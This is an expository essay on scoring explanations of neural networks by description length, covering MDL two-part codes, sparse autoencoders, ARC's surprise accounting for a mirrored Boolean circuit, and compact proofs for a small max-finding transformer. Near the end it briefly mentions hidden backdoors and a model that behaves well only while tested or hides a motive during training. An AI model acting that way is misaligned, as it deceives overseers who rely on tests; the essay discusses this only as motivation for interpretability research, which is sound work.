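# Scoring explanations of neural networks by bits saved against bits spent

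## How a description is measured in bits

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts over many examples. No person chose the weights one by one, so a complete printout of them explains very little. Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people can follow, what a network computes and how. Researchers have produced many explanations, including labels for single units, diagrams of a few interacting parts, and long dictionaries of the concepts a network seems to use. They have had more trouble ranking these explanations. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue that without a formal framework, nobody can objectively verify or compare such explanations.

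One way to rank explanations of a neural network comes from data compression. If an explanation captures something real about the network, a person who has it should need fewer additional bits to write down what the network does. Those bits are added to the bits needed to write down the explanation itself. The explanation's score is the difference between this total and the number of bits needed to write down the behaviour with no explanation. This follows a general principle of statistics, which *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) states broadly as the view that the best explanation of some data is the one that yields the shortest description of it.

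### Surprisal and entropy

A bit is the amount of information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) gives the example of a relay, a switch with two stable positions, which can store one bit. N relays can store N bits, because together they have 2^N possible settings and log₂(2^N) = N. Picking out one item from eight equally likely ones therefore takes three bits, and picking one from 1,024 takes ten.

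Outcomes are seldom equally likely, and a sensible code gives the common ones short codewords, as the telegraph code does with its single dot for E. A budget limits how short the codewords can be. If a receiver is to cut a stream of 0s and 1s into codewords without commas, no codeword may begin with another complete codeword. Under that rule the codeword 0 uses up half of all possible strings, since nothing else may now start with 0. A two-bit codeword uses up a quarter, and a codeword of L bits uses up 2^-L. The shares cannot add up to more than one. Now give each outcome a share equal to its probability p. Its codeword length L then satisfies 2^-L = p, which is to say

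L = log2(1/p).

An outcome with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, a one-in-ten event 3.32 bits, a nine-in-ten event 0.15 bits, and a certain event 0 bits. Nobody can send 0.15 of a binary digit, but Grünwald points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that the code length for a whole sequence needs rounding up only once, which adds at most one bit.

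Entropy is the average surprisal of a source. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of p × log2(1/p). One of Shannon's toy languages has five letters with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Its entropy is 2.12 bits per letter, against 2.32 if all five were equally common. Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. If the outcomes follow the stated probabilities, no code can average fewer bits per outcome than the entropy, and a code built on wrong probabilities averages more.

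A short description is hard to get by luck. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(m+1) descriptions of m bits or less, so, as Grünwald shows, at most a fraction 2^-k of all strings can be shortened by more than k bits. The chance of saving more than 20 bits is therefore below one in a million. This argument holds only if the code is fixed before anyone sees the data. Afterwards, someone can always devise a code that assigns the codeword "1" to the observed sequence and no codeword to any other. To prevent this, the description length must include the bits needed to specify anything tailored to the data.

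### Two-part codes

Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle, or MDL, in 1978, in a paper whose two-part code is still the easiest version to understand. A sender and a receiver agree in advance on a language for hypotheses. The sender first transmits a hypothesis H, which takes L(H) bits. The sender then transmits the data D in a code built from the probabilities that H gives, which takes L(D|H) = log2(1/P(D|H)) bits. MDL tells the sender to pick the hypothesis that makes

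L(H) + L(D|H)

as small as possible.

Grünwald illustrates the trade-off with curves drawn through points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to state but misses most points, and the sender must spell out every miss. For any n points there is also a polynomial of degree n−1 that passes through all of them and leaves no misses to send. Its n coefficients can then cost about as much as the points did, and between the points it wanders wherever the accidents of the sample take it. The shortest total usually belongs to a fairly simple curve with small errors. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, restate the rule at the margin: extra bits in the first part must buy at least as large a cut in the second. (They work mainly with a different scheme, the online code, in which the sender never transmits the hypothesis and the receiver relearns it from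 the data already received.)

In MDL, "noise" means the bits that remain in L(D|H) under the best hypothesis found. Grünwald uses the word only for bits that the current hypothesis fails to compress, since nobody can rule out a better hypothesis that would compress them. This caution applies more strongly to neural networks than to most data. Gauderis and colleagues note that the network is fully known and has no randomness of its own to account for a bad fit, so the unexplained bits have a cause somewhere in the weights, even if no short phrase describes it.

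Bayes' rule makes the probability of a hypothesis given the data proportional to P(H) × P(D|H), its prior probability times the probability it gives the data. *Probabilistic Learning*, a page of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, takes the negative logarithm of that product and gets the two-part code, with log2(1/P(H)) as L(H). The most probable hypothesis is therefore the one that gives the shortest total description. A hypothesis that takes 40 bits to state has a prior probability of one in 2^40, or roughly one in a trillion, and a hypothesis whose total description is ten bits shorter than another's is favoured by odds of about a thousand to one.

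Grünwald nonetheless rejects the claim that MDL is a special case of Bayesian inference. A Bayesian prior expresses degrees of belief, which are awkward to assign to models one knows are all false. MDL uses probabilities only to get short codes. This suits interpretability well, because hardly anyone who labels a unit "fires after a digit" thinks the label is literally true, and they can still use MDL to assess how useful it is.

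The basic two-part scheme has a principled code for the data, with lengths log2(1/P(D|H)), but no comparable rule for stating hypotheses. This makes L(H), the length of the hypothesis in bits, the weak part of the score, since the same hypothesis can be short in one language and long in another.

### The account for an explanation

To score an explanation of a network, Gauderis and colleagues put the network's behaviour in the place of the data and the explanation in the place of the hypothesis. The second part of the message becomes the cost of correcting the explanation until it matches what the network does. Four terms are enough to keep the account. The baseline is the number of bits it takes to state the behaviour when no explanation is given. The explanation cost is the number of bits it takes to state the explanation. The residual cost is the number of bits it still takes to state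 the behaviour once the receiver has the explanation. And

net saving = baseline − explanation cost − residual cost.

An explanation earns credit only if its net saving is positive. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies formal explanations of neural networks, calls the sum of the last two terms "total surprise".

The score subtracts the bits needed to state the explanation. Shannon proved that, on average, learning one thing never raises the uncertainty about another. Without the subtraction, a worthless explanation could therefore never lower the score, and many worthless ones together would look like progress.

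An invented example shows the account at work; the numbers and the arithmetic are our own. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that one neuron, a single unit of the network, fires on 100 of 1,000 tokens, and that sender and receiver both have the text and know that the neuron fires one time in ten. Each firing then costs log2(10) bits and each silence log2(10/9), so the baseline is

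100 × 3.32 + 900 × 0.152 = 332 + 137 = 469 bits.

Someone now proposes the label "fires after a digit". We assume it takes 40 bits to state, which is reasonable. The label has 19 characters including spaces, which would take about 90 bits if every letter and space were equally likely. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly half redundant, which reduces the total to about 45 bits.

The label picks out 110 tokens. The neuron fires on 95 of them and stays silent on 15. Of the other 890 tokens it fires on 5. Given the firing rate in each group, the receiver still needs

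95 × log2(110/95) + 15 × log2(110/15) = 20.1 + 43.1 = 63.2 bits

for the first group and

5 × log2(890/5) + 885 × log2(890/885) = 37.4 + 7.2 = 44.6 bits

for the second. The residual cost is about 108 bits and the net saving 469 − 40 − 108 = 321. Most of the residual comes from the 20 tokens on which the label is wrong, since those are the surprising ones. Each of the five unexpected firings costs about 7.5 bits.

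A list of the 100 positions where the neuron fires is a description that is never wrong. Specifying which 100 positions out of 1,000 takes about 464 bits, even with the most efficient code. (Writing out the positions one by one, at about ten bits each, would take nearly 1,000 bits because it also sends their order, which is unnecessary.) The list leaves no errors to correct, so the net saving is 5 bits. This saving is an artefact, because the code for the list relies on the receiver already knowing that there are exactly 100 firings, while the baseline assumes only a rate of one in ten. If the baseline also used the exact count, it would take 464 bits too, and the list would save nothing.

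Accuracy ranks the descriptions differently. The list is right on every token, the digit label on 98 per cent of tokens, and the label "never fires" on 90 per cent, even though it leaves all 100 firings to be located and saves no bits.

By this account, a label should include more detail only if the detail saves more bits than it adds. Suppose the 15 false alarms all come from digits inside dates, and an exception for dates adds 25 bits to the label. The residual falls from 108 bits to 45, so the exception saves 63 bits and is worth including. If it removed only 3 of the 15 false alarms, it would save 9 bits but still add 25, and the plainer label would score better despite being less accurate.

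| Description of the neuron | Explanation cost | Residual cost | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, beyond the firing rate | 0 | 469 | 0 |
| "Fires after a digit" | 40 | 108 | 321 |
| The same, with an exception that removes 15 errors | 65 | 45 | 359 |
| The same, with an exception that removes 3 errors | 65 | 99 | 305 |
| List of the 100 positions | 464 | 0 | 5 |

These totals leave out some of the information the receiver needs. They don't include the bits for sending the two firing rates, which were computed from the data. Grünwald uses log2(n+1) bits to encode a count between 0 and n. Encoded this way, the label's two counts take about 17 bits and the baseline's single count about 10, which lowers the net saving only slightly, from 321 bits to about 315. The totals also leave out the text itself. This is standard practice, and Yang and colleagues likewise assume that both sides already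 have the inputs and count only the bits for the outputs. The totals also treat knowledge of English, including the meaning of "digit", as shared. Anything the sender and receiver share beforehand adds no bits, so a score can change a lot depending on what is treated as shared.

### Activations, features and lossy codes

The example recorded only whether the neuron fired, but a network computes a number at each unit. Researchers call the numbers it computes while processing an input its activations. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the activations at one layer form a list of 768 numbers for every token. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains that no finite number of bits can store a real value without loss, so an exact description of the activations is impossible if they are treated as real numbers.

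The way out is to accept some error and ask how many bits are needed to stay within it. The rate is the cost of sending the code, and the distortion is the error left after decoding, often the mean of the squared differences between original and copy. Shannon defined the rate of a source at a given fidelity as the smallest rate of any scheme that achieves that fidelity. For white noise he found an exact formula, which per number sent comes to

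½ × log2(Q/N) bits,

where Q is the variance of the source and N the mean squared error the receiver will tolerate. Halving the typical size of the error divides N by four and so costs one more bit per number. Precision therefore has a price, and a comparison of two lossy explanations means little unless both are held to the same distortion. Otherwise the sloppier one looks cheaper. Gauderis and colleagues adopt this form of the problem for interpretability: they fix how faithful an explanation must be and then look for the least complex one that qualifies.

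Much of the work on explaining activations concerns features, which are directions in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept each. For example, if a direction stood for French text, the activations on a French sentence would point partly in that direction. Researchers look for features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after first turning it into an intermediate code. In a classic autoencoder, as *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) describes it, the code has far fewer entries than the input, which forces the network to compress. A sparse autoencoder's code may have many more entries than its input, but only a few of them can be nonzero for any one input. A common way to achieve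 this is to penalize the size of the entries during training. The second half of the network, the decoder, multiplies each nonzero entry by a fixed feature vector and adds the results to approximate the original activations.

An SAE's decoder holds the full list of feature vectors, called the dictionary. L0 is the average number of features active on one input. A low L0 means each input is described with a few concepts, so researchers often use L0 as a proxy for how understandable an SAE is.

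In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) treat an SAE's description of activations as a two-part code. The sender transmits the SAE's code for each input, along with a decoder that turns codes back into approximate activations. A code with thousands of entries can still make a short message, because the sender only has to name the few active features and give their strengths. They caution that the features an SAE finds need not be the true factors behind the data.

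Each token in this message adds bits for its code, while the dictionary takes a fixed number of bits however many tokens follow, so Ayonrinde and colleagues observe that the codes dominate once the dataset is large. Later papers disagree on whether this is a good reason to leave the dictionary out of the total. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats the SAE's parameters as shared infrastructure and counts only the code towards the rate. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) counts bits for the code, for the remaining error down to a chosen distortion, and for the dictionary, spreading the dictionary's bits over the tokens it is used to encode.

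*Structuring Sparsity* used its more complete count of bits to compare dictionaries of different kinds. On activations from DINOv3, a network that processes images, it compared the ordinary SAE with a method that gives each concept a small block of dimensions instead of a single direction. At a distortion of 0.2, the block method needed fewer bits at every dictionary width and sparsity level tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions.

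## A Boolean circuit that always outputs TRUE: surprise accounting

A label such as "fires after a digit" describes when a neuron fires, but not how the network's wiring causes this. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to score explanations that do describe the cause. Its worked example is a circuit of logic gates that outputs TRUE for every input. The circuit is small enough for a reader to check every bit in the accounting by hand.

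### Why an exhaustive check is a bad explanation

In an appendix to *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) consider a circuit with n inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, that always gives the same output. Running the circuit on all 2^n input combinations proves this. They accept this exhaustive check as an explanation, but a bad one, because it replaces the question of why the output is always the same with the equally puzzling question of why all 2^n steps of the proof happened to work out.

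They therefore want to add two kinds of surprise: how unlikely the fact still looks to someone who has seen the argument, and how surprising it is that the argument exists at all. They have no measure of the latter, only the intuition that it grows with length, because some steps of an argument involve coincidences. If every step counts as a coincidence, the quality of an argument is

log(estimated probability of the fact, given the argument) − length of the argument.

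They call this exact form unreasonable, because length is too crude a measure of how surprising an argument is. But it still shows the problem with the exhaustive check. Suppose logarithms are to base 2 and each step counts as one bit. With no argument, 2^n fair coin tosses must all come up TRUE, so the score is −2^n. With the exhaustive check, the fact is certain and the logarithm is zero, but the check's 2^n steps subtract 2^n bits, so the score is again −2^n.

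The estimated probability in this formula comes from what Christiano and colleagues call the presumption of independence, under which one multiplies the probabilities of two events if nobody has noticed a connection between them. Their standard example is twin primes, such as 11 and 13. A number near N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so a first guess is that x and x + 2 are both prime with probability 1/(ln N)². The same guess for x and x + 1 is far too high because one of the two is always even, and anyone who notices this has to revise the estimate.

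ARC calls an argument of this type a heuristic explanation. It assumes no structure except what someone has pointed out, gives a best guess, and remains open to correction. A proof has to rule out all other structure, which people often can't do even when hardly anyone doubts the conclusion. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Interpretability researchers already reason heuristically. When they find strong weights from an early curve-detecting neuron in an image network to a later one, they conclude that the early neuron drives the late one, without first proving that no other neuron cancels the signal.

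### Four explanations of one circuit

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) expresses the idea in bits. The total surprise is the surprise of the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains given the explanation. The first term reflects how many times the explanation "just 'worked out'" for no apparent reason, or equivalently how many free parameters it has.

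The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, which take the same eight inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine those results, and a seventh gate combines the last two. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, and an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is. Some wires into the gates carry a NOT, which reverses the signal. Beyond this layout the circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for every input anyone tries.

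Eight inputs allow 256 combinations. If each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, then without an explanation the outputs carry 256 bits of surprise, and the explanation adds zero bits to the total.

**The final gate is an OR.** An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times in four. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. Each output then has a surprisal of log2(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits, or 106.25 bits for all 256 outputs. The total surprise falls to 107.25 bits. This doesn't prove that the circuit always outputs TRUE, since most circuits that end in an OR gate output FALSE for some inputs.

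The NOTs follow a pattern when each wire in the top half is paired with its counterpart in the bottom half. At the eight inputs, exactly one wire of each pair carries a NOT. In the seven pairs further along, including the two wires into the final gate, either both wires carry a NOT or neither does. These 15 matches account for 15 bits of the explanation, and the final gate adds one more, for a total of 16.

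The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree. At the inputs, paired signals are always opposite, a correlation of −1. ARC gives the correlations after the three layers of gates as −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125 and leaves the exact argument to the reader. Ours runs as follows. Write +1 for TRUE and −1 for FALSE. A gate with inputs a and b outputs

(a + b)/2 + (1 − ab)/2 for OR,

(a + b)/2 − (1 − ab)/2 for AND.

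The term (1 − ab)/2 changes sign with the type of gate. Nobody has yet noticed a relation between the gate types in the two halves, so under the presumption of independence we treat the signs as unrelated, and on average this term adds nothing to the correlation. That leaves the term (a + b)/2. If a and b each have correlation r with their counterparts and none with anything else, the outputs have correlation (r + r)/4 = r/2. Each layer of gates therefore halves the correlation. Later NOTs leave it unchanged, because they reverse both signals of a pair or neither.

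With a correlation of −0.125, both inputs to the final OR are FALSE with probability 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875. The output is therefore TRUE with probability 0.78125, so the residual surprise is 256 × log2(1/0.78125) = 91.17 bits. The total is 107.17 bits, barely lower than before.

Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. These seven matches add seven more bits. De Morgan's laws say that NOT(a AND b) equals (NOT a) OR (NOT b), and that NOT(a OR b) equals (NOT a) AND (NOT b). So if a bottom gate's inputs are the negations of the matching top gate's inputs, its output is the negation of the top gate's output. This carries through every layer, so the bottom half always computes the negation of the top half. Since a statement or its negation is always true, the residual surprise is zero, and the total surprise is 23 bits.

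| Explanation | Explanation cost | Residual cost | Total surprise | Bits added at this step | Bits saved at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 | – | – |
| Final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 | 1 | 149.75 |
| Plus the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 | 15 | 15.08 |
| Plus the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 | 7 | 91.17 |

The full explanation has a net saving of 233 bits, but how much of that is credited to each part depends on the order in which the parts are noticed. In the table, the pattern of NOTs comes first, with a net saving of 0.08 bits, and the pattern of gates then adds 84.17. If someone notices the gates first, a signal in the bottom half is still as likely to agree with its counterpart as to oppose it. By our calculation, the correlation at the final gate therefore stays at zero, and the seven bits spent on the gates save nothing. Adding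 the pattern of NOTs then saves 106.25 bits for 15 spent, a net saving of 91.25.

### Where the 256 bits come from

The baseline treats the 256 outputs as separate coin tosses, although one circuit produces them all. Our own check below assumes the probabilities that ARC uses to count the bits spent on the explanation. Each gate is independently AND or OR with equal probability, and each wire independently has a NOT with probability 1/2.

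The layout has 15 gates and 30 wires, so there are 2^45 possible circuits, all equally likely. Anything true of at least one circuit therefore has a surprisal of at most 45 bits. A random circuit has the mirrored structure with probability 2^-23, or about one in eight million, and any circuit with that structure always outputs TRUE. So before any explanation, the circuit's always outputting TRUE has a surprisal of at most 23 bits.

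The true figure is much lower, because many circuits that are not mirror images also always output TRUE. This happens when the final gate is an OR and the two halves are never FALSE together. Let p be the probability that a matching pair of signals, one from each half, is never FALSE together. At the inputs p is 1/2. One layer later it depends on the two gates that combine the signals. If both are OR, it is enough for one of the two incoming pairs to have the property. If one is AND and the other OR, both pairs need it. If both are AND, the property always fails. The new value of p is therefore

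(2p − p²)/4 + 2p²/4 = (2p + p²)/4.

Over three layers, p falls from 0.5 to 0.31, 0.18 and then 0.098. The final gate is an OR half the time, so about one circuit in twenty always outputs TRUE, which is a surprisal of 4.3 bits.

Someone who did this sum could claim a total surprise of 4.3 bits without looking at any of the gates. On a literal reading of the formula, that is a better score than the 23-bit explanation gets. But the sum only shows that circuits with this layout are often constant, and doesn't explain why this one is.

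The 233 bits are therefore a saving for an observer who assumes the outputs are independent and has not worked out how circuits of this type behave. This fairly describes most people looking at a neural network, for which nobody could do the equivalent calculation. But the method counts the bits for the explanation by assuming random gates and the bits for the behaviour by assuming random outputs, so the total, unlike the one for the neuron label, is not the length of a message in one agreed code.

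### When to stop looking for a better explanation

Some behaviour has no short explanation. A network that has memorised a thousand unrelated facts may only be looking them up, and it is unclear whether a lookup table then counts as an explanation. ARC would decide by comparing total surprise. If the network generalises, an explanation of how it does so may have a lower total than the table. If no explanation has a lower total, the table is good enough. Similarly, for a cryptographic hash function, a circuit designed to scramble its input, ARC would not expect any explanation to achieve a lower total than treating the output as random.

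To judge whether a better explanation exists, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Optimisation can also be counted in bits, since picking one option out of 2^k is k bits of selection.

ARC built the circuit by choosing the gates and NOTs of the top half at random, copying that half, negating the copy by De Morgan's laws, and joining the halves with an OR. This imposed 22 matches between the halves and one choice of final gate, or 23 bits of structure, which equals the total surprise. ARC concludes that no structure remains to exploit, unless the construction was accidentally redundant or some pattern arose by chance.

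The circuit's final gate is an OR of two halves, so it always outputs TRUE if the halves are opposites. De Morgan's laws let us move a NOT from a gate's output to its inputs by swapping AND and OR. Repeating this moves every NOT back to the eight inputs. Each half is then determined by 15 choices: whether each of the eight inputs is negated, and whether each of the seven gates is AND or OR. The halves are opposites if all 15 choices are opposite. The explanation therefore uses 15 bits for these choices and one for the final OR, and these 16 bits leave no remaining surprise.

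The explanation can use even fewer bits if it drops the requirement that paired gates differ. In the rewritten circuit, a pair of ORs would not change the output, so it is enough that no pair consists of two ANDs. Each pair meets this condition with probability 3/4, so specifying it takes 0.415 bits per pair instead of 1. The total is then about 12 bits, and the output is still certain to be TRUE.

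A match between total surprise and optimisation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. ARC's construction selected for more than the circuit's behaviour required, and the 23-bit explanation described the surplus too. Training may well also select for more than a neural network's behaviour requires, and nobody has a record of the network's construction to compare with.

### The choice of reference class

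Counting one bit for the final OR assumes that the gate was drawn at random from two equally common types. The number of bits an explanation uses depends on a reference class, which is a set of objects, with probabilities, from which the explained object is treated as a random draw. Here the reference class is the set of circuits with this layout, where coin tosses determine the gate types and the placement of NOTs.

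The number of bits an explanation takes depends on the assumed class of circuits. Suppose the class also included NAND and NOR gates, which are AND and OR with the output reversed, and all four types were equally common. The final OR and the seven gate matches would then take 2 bits each, so the same explanation would take 2 + 15 + 14 = 31 bits. If instead half of all circuits in the class were mirror images joined by an OR, recognising one would take a single bit. The circuit and the wording of the explanation are the same in all three cases, and surprise accounting does not determine which class is right. This remains an obstacle to making the method formal.

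Telling someone that a particular gate out of 15 is an OR also requires identifying the gate, which takes log2(15) = 3.9 bits if every gate is equally likely to be mentioned. ARC's account leaves these bits out. This matters little here, because the final gate is an obvious place to look and the two patterns cover every pair. It would matter in a large network, where someone could search millions of components for a lucky coincidence and report only that one. The remedy, as with a code chosen after seeing the data, is to count the bits needed to specify the choice.

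A fixed distribution also causes problems for the estimates themselves. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) look for rules that a good heuristic estimator should obey. Their main principle is that it should not be able to predict its own errors. They illustrate this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no information, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 moves the guess to 90.5, and proofs of all twenty digits bring it to the true value, 78. Before it is given a proof, the estimator should not be able to predict whether the proof will raise or lower its estimate.

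One way to make the principle exact is to fix a distribution of similar problems and require the errors to average to zero over it. Christiano and colleagues tried this on two problems and concluded that it was unlikely to succeed. In the first, estimating the expected product of correlated random variables, the most straightforward exact way to merge several partial estimates was computationally intractable. The second was estimating the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs. The merged estimate met the requirement, but it was sometimes negative for matrices whose entries were all positive, which is impossible for a permanent. The paper doesn't count the bits an argument uses, so even a satisfactory estimator would leave open how to count the bits spent on an explanation.

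### How surprise accounting differs from MDL

Total surprise looks like the two-part code of MDL. ARC compares it to the Bayesian information criterion, which scores a statistical model by how badly it fits plus a penalty for each free parameter. But MDL chooses a model for a set of data, and here the natural data are the 256 possible inputs, each paired with the output TRUE. The shortest model of those data is a circuit that ignores its input and outputs TRUE. If the model must be made of gates, x OR (NOT x) works, where x is any one of the input bits.

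Replacing the circuit with a simpler one that always outputs TRUE works for someone who only wants to transmit the outputs, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why a circuit with 15 gates behaves as it does. Surprise accounting keeps the given circuit and scores explanations of its behaviour.

Surprise accounting also has to exclude the "explanation" that the circuit always outputs TRUE. This sentence is short, and accepting it leaves no remaining surprise. But the method measures how unlikely an explanation was to hold, regardless of its length. An observer who presumes that the outputs are independent gives this sentence a probability of 2^-256, so its surprise is 256 bits and it saves nothing.

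For the neuron label, the number of bits in the explanation depended on the length of its English wording. ARC's account adds no bits for wording, De Morgan's laws, or the idea of pairing up the halves. The two methods can give very different totals. A mirrored circuit with 1,024 inputs instead of eight would have 2,047 matching pairs of wires and 1,023 matching pairs of gates. By our count, its explanation would take 3,071 bits under ARC's account, although the sentence "the bottom half is the negation of the top half" is no longer than before. The net savings in the two examples are therefore not comparable.

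### Finding explanations for real networks

A person found the patterns in the circuit by looking at it, but ARC proposes to automate the search for neural networks. It would start with a generic explanation that has many adjustable parameters, like a version of the circuit explanation in which every pair could be marked "same" or "different". In a real network, the parameters might belong to a statistical model of the activations. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small corrections, would then adjust the parameters to minimize the total surprise. ARC expects this to run alongside the network's own training, so that the explanation can account for how the network developed, including any hidden backdoors. The finished explanation would help check whether the network has some desired property, or flag cases where it produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal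 reason.

The circuit shows why finding an explanation one pattern at a time is difficult. A search that keeps a pattern only if it saves more bits than it takes to describe would gain almost nothing by keeping the pattern of NOTs, and would reject the pattern of gates if it came first. Gradient descent may do better because it can adjust many parameters together, but it still needs small changes to improve the score. An argument can also temporarily make an estimate less accurate, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu do not expect every valid argument to bring an estimate closer to the truth.

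It is also unclear how to start with a network, because the circuit's behaviour was known in advance, whereas a network's safety is what people want to find out. One approach is to explain the test results and see what else the explanation implies. Suppose someone has tried only 100 of the circuit's 256 inputs and got TRUE each time. The baseline is then 100 bits. The mirror explanation uses 23 bits and leaves no surprise, so it saves 77 bits, and it also shows that the output is TRUE for the 156 untested inputs. By our calculation, it is the best of the four explanations when there are at least 54 tests. With fewer, simply observing that the final gate is an OR gives a lower total.

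Networks trained on real data raise a harder problem, because some of what they do has no explanation inside them. A language model continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" because it picked up that fact from its training text, but the reasons Canberra is the capital lie in Australian history. An explanation of the network has to take such facts as given. But if it may take anything as given, it can also include "the model behaves well whenever it is tested", which doesn't help anyone worried that the model behaves well only because it is being tested. There has to be some limit on what an explanation may take as given, and nobody has said how to set it.

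Rewarding short explanations can still draw a search away from the network itself. For example, a network may store the facts that the Moon causes tides and that planets orbit the Sun without storing any connection between them. Newton's law of gravitation would explain both and might well reduce the total surprise. But searching for that law would mean doing physics instead of studying the network, and could use up the computing budget before the search reached anything relevant to safety.

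Gradient descent settles which facts a network memorises and which it derives from a general rule by reducing the error on the training data, without anyone specifying the split. An optimistic reply is that a good enough score might do the same for explanations. I find the sceptical side more convincing, at least until someone writes down such a score and shows it working on a network trained on real data. Training only has to find whatever improves performance, while a safety explanation also has to reveal a hidden motive that makes no difference to performance during training, without covering thousands of other details that make no difference either.

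Working on purely mathematical tasks avoids the problem for a time, since everything about such a task can in principle be explained, but any network that could realistically cause harm will have learned from real data. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview, proposes using ordinary sampling for facts about the world (such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework), because nothing has optimised the world to fool an observer. Under this proposal, the network's weights need a stricter analysis, because training has optimised them to look good. The principle is sensible, but the network stores its facts about the world in the same weights, and separating those facts from the rest is much of the difficulty.

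### Later attempts to make the idea exact

ARC has since stopped trading explanation bits against residual bits. Its *Competing with sampling*, which describes work from 2025, instead limits the length of an explanation to roughly the size of the network and requires that estimates made using the explanation be at least as accurate as those from random sampling. An explanation could meet the first version of this requirement by simply containing the answer, so ARC now requires good estimates on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

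The same post addresses the problem of search by conjecturing that every training procedure has a corresponding explaining procedure that takes about as long and builds up the explanation during training. The conjecture is not yet fully formal because it requires the estimates to be "mechanistic", meaning deduced from the network's structure rather than extrapolated from examples, and ARC has no exact definition of that word. Surprise accounting still appears in the documentation of *candle-mi*, a software library, which lists the number of remaining bits of surprise as one of two ways to evaluate an estimate of a small model's behaviour and credits both to a blog on AlgZoo, a collection of models.

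The later overview returns to compression and suggests, as a best guess, that structure is easiest to communicate through ideas related to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and sophistication. Roughly, an object's sophistication is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the object is typical, so that the bits needed to pick it out look random. For ARC's circuit, such a set would be the mirrored circuits joined by an OR. The circuit is typical of that set, and the 21 coin tosses that fixed its top half are noise.

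This approach would require the explanation to specify the reference class, and would count the bits needed to do so, instead of assuming the class at the start. That would answer the objection about arbitrary classes better than anything in the 2024 account, though the length of a program still depends on the programming language. So far it is a direction for research. According to the overview, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it to improve estimates, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

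## A transformer that finds the largest number: proof length and estimation error

ARC built its circuit around an explanation, but a trained network isn't guaranteed to have one, so ARC also funded work on a tiny trained network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network that finds the largest of four numbers, and used what they learned about it to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. They measure the length of the proof instead of bits spent, and how close the proved bound comes to the network's true accuracy instead of bits saved.

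### Two proofs that need no understanding

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with only one layer and one attention head. An attention head gives each input token a weight and passes on a weighted average of the tokens' information. The input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The network gives each of the 64 possible answers a score, called a logit, and chooses the answer with the highest logit. By our count it has 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, and on average they were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

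There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so one way to prove a network's accuracy is to run them all. This brute-force proof gives the exact figure and takes about 2^47 floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. At the other extreme, a proof that the accuracy is at least zero takes no computation. Neither proof involves any knowledge of how the network works. (Gross and colleagues stopped at four numbers because brute force was not feasible for longer sequences.)

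Every proof in between has two parts: a program that takes in the weights and outputs a number, and an argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is the number of steps the program takes to run. The argument is not counted because it is much shorter than even the list of weights. Since the argument holds for all weights, a mistaken idea about the network can make the bound weak but not false.

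### How knowledge of the network shortens a proof

The QK circuit sets how much attention each token receives, and the OV circuit sets what an attended token adds to the logits. A direct path also carries the last token to the output without passing through the attention head.

Gross and colleagues analysed one network and found that it uses a simple method. The attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number goes up by one. Attention weights are exponentials of these scores, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it, and the largest one usually dominates. The OV circuit then copies whatever the head attends to. Copying is reliable for numbers above 6 or so, and all four numbers are too small to be copied reliably in only about one in 7,000 sequences. The order of the numbers and the direct path hardly matter. The same description fitted all 151 networks,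 so it is less likely to be tailored to one of them.

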